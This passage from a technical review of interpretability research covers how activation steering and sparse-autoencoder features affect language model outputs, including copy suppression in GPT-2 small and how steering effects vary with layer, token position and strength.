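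After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next, so the activation at "and" has a component along the output direction for "love". The output layer reads that component and raises the logit of "love". Attention head L10H7 uses the same component as a query and attends back to the earlier "love". Its value and output matrices then turn the content of that earlier word into a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for the correct word, "war".

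McDougall and colleagues tested both halves of this mechanism using the model's weights. They used each token's output direction as a query and compared it with the keys of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the token's own key scored highest. They then calculated how attending to each token changes the logits. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell the most.

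The head behaves similarly on real text. When L10H7 attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, the remainder accounted for 76.9% of its effect on the model's output probabilities, averaged over a large sample of web text.

Copy suppression makes the total effect of a direction depend on the prompt even when the direct effect does not. Steering GPT-2 small before layer 10 along the output direction for "love" directly raises the logit of "love" in every prompt. If "love" has not occurred earlier, L10H7 has no copy of it to attend to, so this head does not reduce the increase. If "love" has occurred, steering also strengthens the head's attention to it, which lowers the logit. For illustration, suppose the direct effect is +2 and the head lowers the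 logit by 3 times its attention to "love". If steering raises that attention from 0.2 to 0.5, the head lowers the logit by a further 0.9, and the total effect is +1.1.

It is unclear how large this difference is in practice, because McDougall and colleagues did not steer the model in this way and do not explain precisely how strongly the head acts in each context. They did find that most of L10H7's effect on the model's loss came through the direct path from its output to the logits. Up to half of the remainder came through L11H10, another suppressing head one layer later.

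L10H7 and L11H10 do the same thing in a quite different task. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) used prompts containing a statement that conflicts with a fact the model has learned. The two heads supported the learned fact by attending to the false answer in the prompt and lowering its logit. McDougall and colleagues found weaker instances of copy suppression in Pythia models. They also found heads in GPT-2 medium that match the pattern, but did not work out the mechanism there in as much detail.

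### Compensation by later heads

Because L10H7 responds to predictions, it also responds when an intervention removes one. McDougall and colleagues studied this on sentences that introduce John and Mary and end with a phrase like "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", which the model completes with "John". Three heads, called name movers, copy "John" to the output. Ablating them reduces the model's preference for "John" over "Mary" less than expected, because later heads make up for part of the loss.

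L10H7 and L11H10 account for 39% of this compensation. In the unmodified model, they partly suppress "John", but not enough to change the top prediction. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction, so the two heads attend less to "John" and subtract less from its logit.

Other heads, called backup heads, raise the logit of a name they attend to, but they attend to it less when the name movers have already copied it. Without the name movers, they compensate by attending to "John" more and copying it themselves.

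The backup heads and the suppressing heads both read the name movers' output, but apparently not the same part of it. When McDougall and colleagues removed the output direction for "John" from the change that reached the later heads' queries, most backup heads responded much as before, so these heads must depend mainly on other directions in the name movers' output. The suppressing heads depended only partly on the output direction.

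Kamath and colleagues found signs of similar compensation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of its heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts.

So ablating an SAE feature may have a small effect either because the feature does little or because it does a lot in a prompt where other heads can make up for its removal.

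### What a feature's weights predict

Since the readers' weights are fixed, it should be possible to predict some of a feature's effects without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tried this for SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They multiplied each decoder direction by the output matrix, as in the direct effect, and called the feature semantic if the result met three criteria:

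- The ten tokens it promotes most are spelled similarly, like "http" and "HTTP".
- Those ten tokens have similar embeddings in the model.
- The scores of the top 100 tokens have low entropy, so the push is concentrated on a few of them.

About a quarter of features passed in the two Gemma models and a fifth in Llama. These shares depend heavily on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer. For Gemma-2-2B, varying the thresholds changed the share from 50% to 10%.

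They then tested the predictions by ablating features in the two larger models. At each of eight layers per model, they took 100 semantic features and ran the model on the prompt that activates each feature most, cut off at the token where its activation peaks. They paired each feature with a non-semantic one that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. Removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing the matched feature changed the same logit by 0.02 to 0.12.

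Part of this gap is built into the comparison, because it uses the logit of the semantic feature's own top token, which we have no reason to expect the matched feature to affect. However, the semantic features also changed the output probabilities as a whole far more than their matches did. The edits may also differ in size, because ablation removes zd and the pairs are matched on the length of d but not on z. The semantic feature was at its peak, while the matched one was only known to be active, so ablating the semantic feature was probably the larger edit in many pairs.

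Even with those reservations, the test shows that the output layer's reading of a semantic feature can strongly affect the real output. Each feature was tested only on the one prompt where it was most active, so the test does not show whether the effect is consistent across prompts.

Liu and Deng applied the same approach to attention. For every head in the next layer, they calculated the attention each feature would give to every other feature if each were alone at its position. A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gives over 95% of its attention to ten others. A feature is a key hub if the ten features that attend to it most give it, on average, more than 25% of their attention. In Gemma-2-9B, about 54% of features were query specialists and 6% were key hubs.

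Ablation supported these labels as well. Removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a matched feature did. For key hubs the ratio was 9 to 37, but the absolute change was small, typically about 0.001 in the average attention from later positions. Most specialists had this role in only a few heads. The method covers only the next layer, so it misses any heads beyond that layer that read the same direction.

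### Input features and output features

People usually steer with a feature to make the model write about the feature's concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that many features work poorly for this because they mainly represent the input. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most through the output matrix.

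The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures what happens when one steers strongly with the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Take the token among the 20 that the model ranks highest, and let p be its probability, r its rank and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Then

output score = (1 − r/V) p after steering − (1 − r/V) p before steering

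In a sample of 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few features scored highly on both.

Two example features show the difference. A layer 8 feature responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. The output matrix indicates that it promotes "primary", but strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" were the preceding word. A layer 22 feature promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fairly coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

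The behavior of the "primary" feature makes sense if different parts of the model use its direction differently. In the output layer, the direction promotes "primary" as the next token. Later heads and neurons seem to use it as information that the current token is "primary", and they promote "school". Features with high scores on both measures can have both effects at once. One such feature, whose top token is "contact", made the model write "lenses" over and over. "Lenses" was also among the 20 tokens that the direction promotes, but much lower on the list than "contact".

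Selecting features by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in each steered text. The average was about 0.5–0.6 for all features and 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. This comparison is partly circular because the output score uses the same 20 tokens.

A more independent test is AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for the concept, for fluency and for following instructions. When features with output scores below 0.1 were removed, the SAE score for Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare against lower SAE scores that the benchmark's creators had published. Each concept in the benchmark comes with one feature, so removing a feature also drops its concept and may leave an easier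 set. Prompting the model for the concept instead of steering it scored about 1.07.

The output score helps find features that can steer the model at all. Like the ablation test on semantic features, it uses one prompt per feature, so a high score doesn't guarantee the same effect on other prompts.

### Trained readers and accidental overlap

A head or neuron may respond to a direction because training tuned it to do so, or only because the direction happens to overlap with another one it uses. Under the superposition hypothesis, some overlap is unavoidable. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the resulting connections interference weights. The model computes with these weights, but they do not help it and may make its predictions worse.

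One way to tell useful connections from accidental ones is to remove a connection and measure the model's loss on ordinary text. If the loss rises, the connection was useful. Another way is to retrain the model from a different random start and compare the connections. In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful connections were clearly positive in both runs, while the accidental ones were unrelated between runs. Olah and colleagues present these results as preliminary.

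A strong direct connection doesn't always have a large or useful effect. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer and calculated the direct connections between its tokens, features and logits. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to any logit promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection made the prediction worse whenever it affected the output, but it rarely had much effect because other paths lowered the same logit. For some features, such as one for Chinese text, the strongest connections were useful.

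Turner and colleagues got better results when they ranked connections by their average effect on the output probabilities. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and the connections with the largest effects were all helpful. The middle of the ranking contained both helpful and harmful connections. Even a single connection typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others.

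By these standards, L10H7 learned during training to read predicted tokens. It follows the same pattern for nearly the whole vocabulary, and removing the head raises the model's loss.

Accidental connections may matter more under steering than on ordinary text. Anthropic's researchers earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they join were never active together. Steering can add a feature in contexts where it is normally inactive, and so bring such a connection into use. Neither study of interference weights tests this, but if it happens, part of a steered feature's effect comes from connections that the model never uses without steering.

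## How does the effect change with the layer and the token position?

An edit can affect only later computation. One made after layer 5 can affect every head and neuron from layer 6 onwards, but one made after the last layer affects only the output layer. Similarly, an edit at an earlier token affects the next prediction only if later tokens attend to it.

When people say that an effect depends on the layer, they may have any of three comparisons in mind.

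| Comparison | Direction | Layer | What can change the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at its own layer, in several prompts | Same | Same | The context |
| One vector inserted at several layers | Same | Different | Which components read it, and how they use it |
| Similar features from SAEs trained at different layers | Similar | Different | Both of these, and the difference in direction |

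Testing one feature in several prompts isolates the effect of context. A researcher can also add the same decoder direction at another layer, but the SAE learned that direction from activations at its own layer, so it may represent something different at the other one.

Most studies of layers compute a new steering vector at every layer, so they make none of these comparisons exactly. A steering vector is a direction that researchers build for a chosen behaviour, often by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. It usually mixes several SAE features. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) used 20 SAE features to reproduce most of the effect of a steering vector in a vision-language model. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.84 between each of 17 concept directions and its best-matching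 SAE feature. Results about steering vectors therefore show at which layers researchers can influence a behaviour, but they are only indirect evidence about a single feature.

### Later edits meet fewer readers

When three layers remain after a push, its first-order expansion has eight terms, and only d is independent of context. Each further layer doubles the number of terms. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0, so a push after layer 12 has 13 layers remaining and 8,192 terms. A push after layer 22 has eight terms, and a push after layer 25 has only d. The number of terms does not measure how much an effect varies, because the terms differ in size. But a later push has fewer terms that depend on context, and fewer layers in which to interact with other active features.

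SAE features seem to act more directly at later layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that ablating features tied to a single token lowered that token's logit in six language models. The layer's depth determined whether the effect passed through later layers or reached the output directly.

Arad and colleagues found a matching trend in their input and output scores. In the first half of the layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and features in the layers between scored low on both. The trend arises partly because the output score counts only tokens that the feature's direction promotes through the output matrix. An early feature that works through later layers can have a large effect and still score near zero. Being in a late layer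 is also not enough to make a feature useful. Steering with features from later layers produced about 0.8 of their top tokens per text, compared with 1.1–1.4 for features that Arad and colleagues chose by output score.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) studied how a steering vector's effect changes as it passes through the model. They used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and changed nothing else in the models. They then compared the shift in each token's activation with the average shift. Effect stability uses the same calculation on logits.

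In the Qwen model, the similarity was at least 0.8 one layer after insertion. It declined over the following layers, though never below 0.3, and rose again towards the end. In the Llama model, it was lowest in the middle layers. So variation grew as the vector's effect passed through more layers, but some of it disappeared before the output. Sinii and colleagues trained these vectors to help on many problems at once, so the effect of an arbitrary SAE feature could vary more.

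### A direction need not keep its meaning

Each layer has its own weights, so a direction that the attention heads in layer 10 use for one purpose may have little effect on the heads in layer 20, even though the residual stream carries it there unchanged. The model may also represent the same concept along a different direction by layer 20, because the layers in between have read the old direction and written a new one.

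*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares steering vectors across layers in four models with 28 to 34 layers. The absolute cosine similarity between a vector and its counterpart two layers away was about 0.5. For vectors eight layers apart, it was close to that of random directions. Vectors built from risk-related personas were an exception and kept a similarity of about 0.4–0.5 over 14 to 16 layers.

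The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained also differed between layers. When the shift from an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly at right angles to the vector trained for that layer. But at the final layer, the average shifts caused by vectors inserted at all layers except the last were similar, with cosines of at least 0.75. Vectors that look unrelated where they are inserted can therefore have similar effects on the output.

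These measurements compare vectors that researchers computed separately for each layer, so they don't show the effect of adding the layer 10 vector at layer 18. They do give a reason to expect a different effect than at layer 10, because the components after layer 18 may respond to a different direction for the same behaviour.

### Similar features from different SAEs

Researchers usually train an SAE on one layer at a time, so nothing in the training links a feature at layer 10 to one at layer 11. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) looked for such links in Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they found the features with the most similar decoder directions in the previous layer's residual stream and in the current layer's attention and MLP outputs. If only the match in the previous residual stream was active,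 the feature had probably carried over from the previous layer, and if only the MLP match was active, the MLP had probably created it.

After about layer 18, fewer features were new and more came from the previous layer. Laptev and colleagues linked features in distant layers by matching them one layer at a time, because meanings change too much for direct matching to work well.

They also tested whether a matched feature helps to cause its successor. At three layers, they removed the earlier feature's contribution at one token and measured how far the later feature's activation fell. It fell further when the removed feature was the only active match than when the MLP or attention output also contained one, so even a feature's effect on its own successor depends on the context.

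A similar decoder direction also does not prove that the later SAE would detect the earlier feature. That depends on the later encoder's weights. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, measure the link with

M_ji = w_j · d_i

where d_i is the decoder direction of feature i and w_j holds the encoder weights of feature j at the next layer. They caution that this is only a potential link, because it leaves out the biases and the rule that decides which features are active.

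Neither these matches nor a shared label shows that two features have the same effect on the output. According to *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, a feature for a given token can be necessary under one family of SAEs and redundant under another, even in the same model.

The links are still useful for steering. Laptev and colleagues tried to suppress the theme of scientific concepts, starting from ten features that ranged from one for gravity at layer 3 to one for particle physics at layer 24. Suppressing matched features across several layers removed the theme with less damage to the text than suppressing the ten alone. When they amplified a theme instead, acting on several layers usually strengthened it but could make the text less coherent.

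### Which layers work for steering?

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) proposes a way to predict which layers are useful for a steering vector. At each layer, Billa applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to the activation, skipping the later layers. The readout accuracy is the share of prompts for which this gives the correct next token, such as "Thursday" after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". In Gemma-2-2B, the readout accuracy was zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of prompt tested, and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

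At each layer, Billa then built a steering vector for one answer from the difference between average activations, and measured how much it raised that answer's probability on other prompts. Within each kind of prompt, readout accuracy and steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.72–0.87 across layers, partly because both increase with depth. With the layer number held constant, the correlation over all the data was 0.51.

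For four of the five kinds of prompt, the layer with the highest readout accuracy gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect. For geography prompts, readout accuracy was highest at layer 25, where the effect was 0.1% of the effect at layer 22.

Billa steered prompts about London towards Paris. Steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", but steering at layer 13 had no effect. The relevant information was present even in early layers where steering did nothing, because a trained classifier could separate the relevant activations with over 93% accuracy at every layer. Billa's explanation is that the vector also needs a suitable direct effect, meaning that it has to promote the right token through the output matrix.

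That explanation suits tests that score one answer token, but other behaviours have different best layers. Billa found that a vector for refusal worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model. The maths vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained for Qwen2.5-Math-7B also worked best in the middle:

| Layer of the vector | Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 14.3% |
| 0 | 35.1% |
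| 16 | 40.1% |
| 24 | 21.1% |
| 27 (last) | 29.4% |
| All layers together | 42.9% |

The low score at layer 24 shows that effects do not always change smoothly with depth. Sinii and colleagues trace this score to the normalisation at the input to layer 25.

The last-layer vector changed the final activation differently from vectors at other layers, with a cosine of only about 0.21 between their effects. Because no layers came after it, it could only make a fixed set of tokens more likely, above all "To" at the start of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the unsteered model's accuracy by 10–11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. The Llama model's last-layer vector similarly made "Step" more likely.

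### Choosing the layer for each input

The best layer can also differ between prompts for the same behaviour. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this on 13 sets of 1,000 two-choice questions, which check whether a model shows a particular persona or a behaviour linked to risks from AI. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with vectors built from average differences between positive and negative answers. For each question, they used seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the difference in log-probability between the two answers as strength changed. The slope of that line, called steerability, is positive if the vector moves the model in the intended direction.

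Using the best layer for each question instead of the best single layer for the whole set raised average steerability by 55% in the Llama model and 86% in the Qwen model. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 layers away in Qwen. These gains are upper limits, because trying every layer on a question and keeping the best result cannot do worse than using a fixed layer.

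For a fairer test, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from the question's text and evaluated it on questions it had not seen.

| Model | Fixed layer | Predicted layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% |

The share of questions that the vector moved the right way rose from 75% to 85% in the Llama model and from 83% to 85% in the Qwen model. The predictor also helped when Gadgil and colleagues added text encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the prompts. In some of those cases, the fixed layer had moved the model the wrong way on average. Results on open-ended text also improved in all but one case, where the fixed layer had a slightly higher average.

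So part of the variation between prompts comes from using one layer for all of them, and some of that variation is predictable. But each layer has its own vector, so changing the layer here also changes the vector. An SAE feature exists at only one layer, so changing the layer for each prompt would mean choosing a different feature for each prompt.

### Adding a vector and subtracting it later

If early layers quickly turn an added vector into some other internal change, the vector itself should soon become unnecessary for the effect. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. As before, the activation a few layers after the addition is h + αd + R(α), where R(α) is what the layers in between have added. Subtracting αd leaves h + R(α), so any remaining effect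 must come from R(α).

They tested seven function vectors in each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A function vector is made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as putting verbs into the past tense. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless they subtracted it late in the model. The earliest layers at which much of the effect survived were 22–24 of 28 in the Qwen model and 18–25 of 32 in the Llama model.

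The original direction therefore had to remain present through most of the model. However, the layers in between might have already cancelled part of the vector, and subtracting all of it would then overshoot.

The vector's direct effect on the output does not seem to explain the result either. When Shih and colleagues added the vector only after the last layer, its average effect was close to zero in both models. They consider this comparison inconclusive because another vector in the same experiment missed a preset numerical tolerance. Still, the results suggest that these vectors affect the output through components in later layers, not through the output matrix alone as in Billa's account.

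In another test, Shih and colleagues kept the task the same but changed which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. Let g₀ be the vector's effect on the score of label 0 minus that of label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same effect when label 1 is correct. Then

S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

S measures support for whichever label is correct, and T measures support for label 0 regardless of its meaning. S was −0.32 in the Qwen model and −0.25 in the Llama model, whereas a vector that represented "the correct answer" would have a positive S. T was −1.09 in Qwen and 0.23 in Llama. Without steering, Qwen followed the changed labels on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. The vector thus partly favoured a particular label even when the prompt had changed what that label meant.

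### Token position

Because a push at an earlier token needs a later head to carry it forward, while a push at the final token also has a direct effect, depth and position interact:

| Position of the edit | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier token | Many heads can still carry it forward | Few or no heads can carry it forward |
| Final token | Direct effect and many later readers | Mostly the direct effect |

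After the last layer, a push at an earlier token cannot change the next prediction, and its influence may fade well before that layer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes an experiment that skips one layer at all tokens up to a chosen position and measures the change only at later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had hardly any effect, apart from some layers at the very top.

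Rajaram and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaVA-NeXT, a model that reads an image as a series of tokens before describing it. They built 50 steering vectors, each pointing from one class of image to another, and added them at all image tokens. The later the layer, the less the descriptions changed towards the new class.

To find out why steering was weaker at late layers, Rajaram and colleagues set all image-token activations at one layer to zero. This ruined the descriptions at early layers but had a negligible effect on their coherence after layer 12. They conclude that the text tokens already contain the image information by then. Coherence is an imperfect measure, since a description of the wrong object can also be coherent, but the weaker steering at late layers supports the same conclusion. Even where steering worked, the outcome depended on the image. When they steered the model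 towards "pizza" on a picture of hay bales on a farm, it described a picnic.

A change at an earlier token can still determine what the model computes later. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a hidden bit through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. At layer 12, they flipped the bit in the activation at the current state's token without changing the text. In one version of the task, the model computed its next state from the flipped value 80% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. Blocking a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of this effect. The same edit led to a different next state when the next move was different.

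The evidence for SAE features is more limited. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a first-layer feature in the very small model Pythia-70m that is active on some subject nouns. Removing the feature from those nouns makes a singular verb less likely later in the sentence, and adding it to other subject nouns makes a singular verb more likely.

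*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) compares selected SAE features with randomly chosen active ones at three positions in multiple-choice prompts. At two of the positions combined, the selected features changed the answer scores more than the random ones did. At the third, the selected features changed the scores less, by an average of 0.154 compared with 0.237 for the random ones. A test at one position can therefore be misleading about how much a feature matters at another.

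### Steering every generated token

People who steer a whole response usually add the vector at every token the model generates, so the effects can build up. The model stores the keys and values of past tokens and reuses them for each new token. Steering therefore affects each new token both directly and through the earlier steered tokens it attends to.

Suppose a head after the edited layer attends equally to all tokens, and the prompt has 20 unsteered tokens. Steered tokens receive 20% of the head's attention when 5 of them follow the prompt, and 80% when 80 do. If nothing else changes, the push that arrives through this head's values is then four times as large with the same α. The push through any one head cannot exceed what it would be if all its attention went to steered tokens, but heads in later layers then read the changed outputs of earlier heads.

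Steering also affects later tokens through the generated text. Once a steered model has written "bridge", that word affects every later token, even if the steering stops. Steering at one layer can change that layer's input at later tokens only through the generated text, because the added vector does not directly affect earlier layers. Two responses may therefore diverge because of one early word. To separate this from the vector's effect at each step, researchers can run the model with and without steering on the same fixed text and compare the logits.

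A vector added at every token position can have different effects at different positions. The last-layer vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained changed probabilities mainly at the first generated token. When the Llama model always chose its most likely token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than adding the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbed later steps, where it was not needed.

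*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) proposes changing the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt, to avoid steering repeatedly. Later tokens can still attend to the changed keys and values, but they are not steered directly. The paper describes this method as more stable than steering at every step and less sensitive to the choice of settings.

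## How does the effect depend on strength and on the other active features?

If the layers after an edit were linear, twice the push would have twice the effect, and pushing along two features at once would have the sum of their separate effects. Curvature breaks both rules. Adding a₁d₁ and a₂d₂ to the activation gives, to second order,

effect ≈ a₁ J d₁ + a₂ J d₂ + ½ a₁² H[d₁, d₁] + ½ a₂² H[d₂, d₂] + a₁a₂ H[d₁, d₂]

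where J and H are the Jacobian and the curvature term from earlier. The squared terms make a feature's effect depend on its own strength, and the last term makes it depend on how much of the other feature is present. Neuron thresholds have both consequences too, even where this expansion misses them.

### One feature at several strengths

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with the same feature at several strengths. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because many of the texts that activate it open with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 12 answers to each at every strength.

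| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Variety of words, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Both adding and subtracting the direction reduced disclaimers. A feature that simply promoted disclaimers would have reduced them only when subtracted.

At +500 the model often used a contemplative voice instead, with phrases like "I am deep in contemplation and introspection", but most of the answers were poor text. Only 12 of 96 had a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for broken text flagged none of the 96 because it detects only very short answers and immediate repetition.

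A feature in Gemma-2-2B-it, labeled as covering disclaimers and comparisons with humans, gives a cleaner example. At a coefficient of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as without steering. The label was therefore incomplete. The results don't show the effect reversing with strength, because as the coefficient rose from −200 to +200, the share of answers with a disclaimer rose or stayed the same, and the share in the "we" voice fell or stayed the same.

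Other features behaved more simply, or only seemed to change their effect. Steering with a feature for humans creating art raised the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary from 0% at a strength of −1000 to 50% at baseline and 99% at +500, after which the share dropped slightly. For a feature about metaphysical questions, this share fell to 1.4% at +1000, but 89% of the texts at that strength were broken.

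To look for more features like the disclaimer one, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the 50 Qwen features most specific to the model's usual introspective style. They generated 12,000 texts and searched for features whose typical vocabulary became much rarer at some strength while the text stayed coherent. They found one candidate, but its texts were strings of single words separated by commas. A second search, based on how far the vocabulary had shifted, also produced only degenerate text.

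These results are weak evidence of how common such switches are. The first search could not have found even the disclaimer feature, whose typical vocabulary became more common at +500. Qwen also starts repeating itself at the strengths that change its style. This problem is less severe in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where one feature introduced its own vocabulary into 50–80% of answers to practical questions, such as how to make tomato soup, without making the text less varied. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not run the 50-feature search on Llama or Gemma.

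### Why a probability can rise and then fall

Even if the logits change linearly with strength, a token's probability can rise and then fall. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves this for a simplified language model. Let m_z be the amount by which each unit of α raises the logit of token z. The softmax then gives

rate of change of p_z = p_z (m_z − m̄)

where m̄ is the average of m over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. As α grows, probability moves to the tokens with the largest m, so m̄ rises. A token gains probability while its own m is above m̄, and loses probability once m̄ has overtaken it. Only the tokens with the very largest m keep gaining at every strength.

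The peak occurs at a different steering strength in each context, because m̄ depends on the probabilities before steering. For example, suppose steering raises the logits of tokens A, B and C by 0, 1 and 2 per unit of α in every context.

| Context | α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| 2 | 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3% | 9% | 88% |

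The push has the same effect on the logits in both contexts, so its effect stability is 1. But it more than triples the probability of B in context 1 and halves it in context 2.

Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory, though they used steering vectors built from average differences rather than SAE features. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in whole responses when a model was steered towards various personas with coefficients from 1 to 20. The intended trait usually peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A minority of traits, mostly involving formatting or style, benefited from stronger steering.

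The disclaimer feature's curve could therefore come from the softmax, nonlinear later layers, or both. Counting phrases in generated text cannot separate these causes, but comparing logits on a fixed text could.

Very strong steering makes outputs more alike by removing the prompt's influence on them. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation and equally long, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with d, and this rises to 0.995 if the added vector is ten times as long. Later layers receive a normalised copy of the residual stream, so what they add to it stays limited however large α becomes. In a model with RMSNorm, the final normalised vector approaches √D d/‖d‖, so the logits at that position approach the same values after every prompt.

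### Do later layers damp small pushes?

A small push may have almost no effect. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of activation space in which the output stays very similar. These seem to be much larger than the regions in which no neuron switches on or off, so the output can stay nearly the same even when some neurons do switch.

An October 2025 post, *activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, traces this damping to the MLPs of GPT-2 Large. The experiment gradually moved an early activation from its value on one prompt to its value on another that differed only in the last token. For some pairs of prompts, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output for much of the way and then switched abruptly to the second's, while for other pairs it changed steadily.

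Each additional layer made the flat stretches flatter and the switch sharper. Holding the attention outputs constant along the path made little difference, but holding the MLP outputs constant removed the flat stretches. The MLPs' Jacobians were also largest around the switch. If SAE directions behave the same way, adding the same amount of a direction could have little effect after one prompt and a large effect after another whose activation is close to a switch.

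Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether models damp pushes along features less than other pushes. A theoretical reason to expect this is that, if features overlap, each active feature produces a little interference along many others, and the model would benefit from suppressing that interference without suppressing real features.

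They turned activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction and recorded how far they had to turn before the second-to-last layer changed by a set amount. They did the same for mixtures of two directions and fitted

(s₁/t₁)^p + (s₂/t₂)^p = 1

Here s₁ and s₂ are the components of the push along the two directions when the response reaches the set amount, and t₁ and t₂ are the pushes needed to reach that amount along each direction alone. If p is 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs the same total push as either one alone, and if p is larger, the mixture needs a larger push.

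| Directions | Average p | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 6% |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 4% |
| Random | 2.03 | 0.5% |

The last column is calculated from the fitted p, since the mixture needs 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the push. The model therefore responds only slightly differently to SAE directions than to their mixtures. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replicated the result for contrasting prompts in six models, but tested SAE features in only one, using 33 of the most active. They also note that damping may have causes other than error correction. For example, later layers may move any unusual activation back towards typical values.

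The results also suggest that prompts differ in their overall sensitivity. The size of the response varied substantially across the experiment's 30 prompts, and this variation was largely shared by all directions. Such variation would change how strong a feature's effect is, but would not by itself change which tokens the feature promotes.

Daniel (2024) measured the effect of pushes in GPT-2 small, averaged over about 2 million tokens. For small pushes at layer 6, the change at layer 11 was proportional to the length of the push, with no flat stretch. Individual contexts could still have flat stretches, because the average can rise steadily if each context switches at a different length. A small enough push has a proportional effect in any smooth network, so damping must mean a gentle slope rather than no response.

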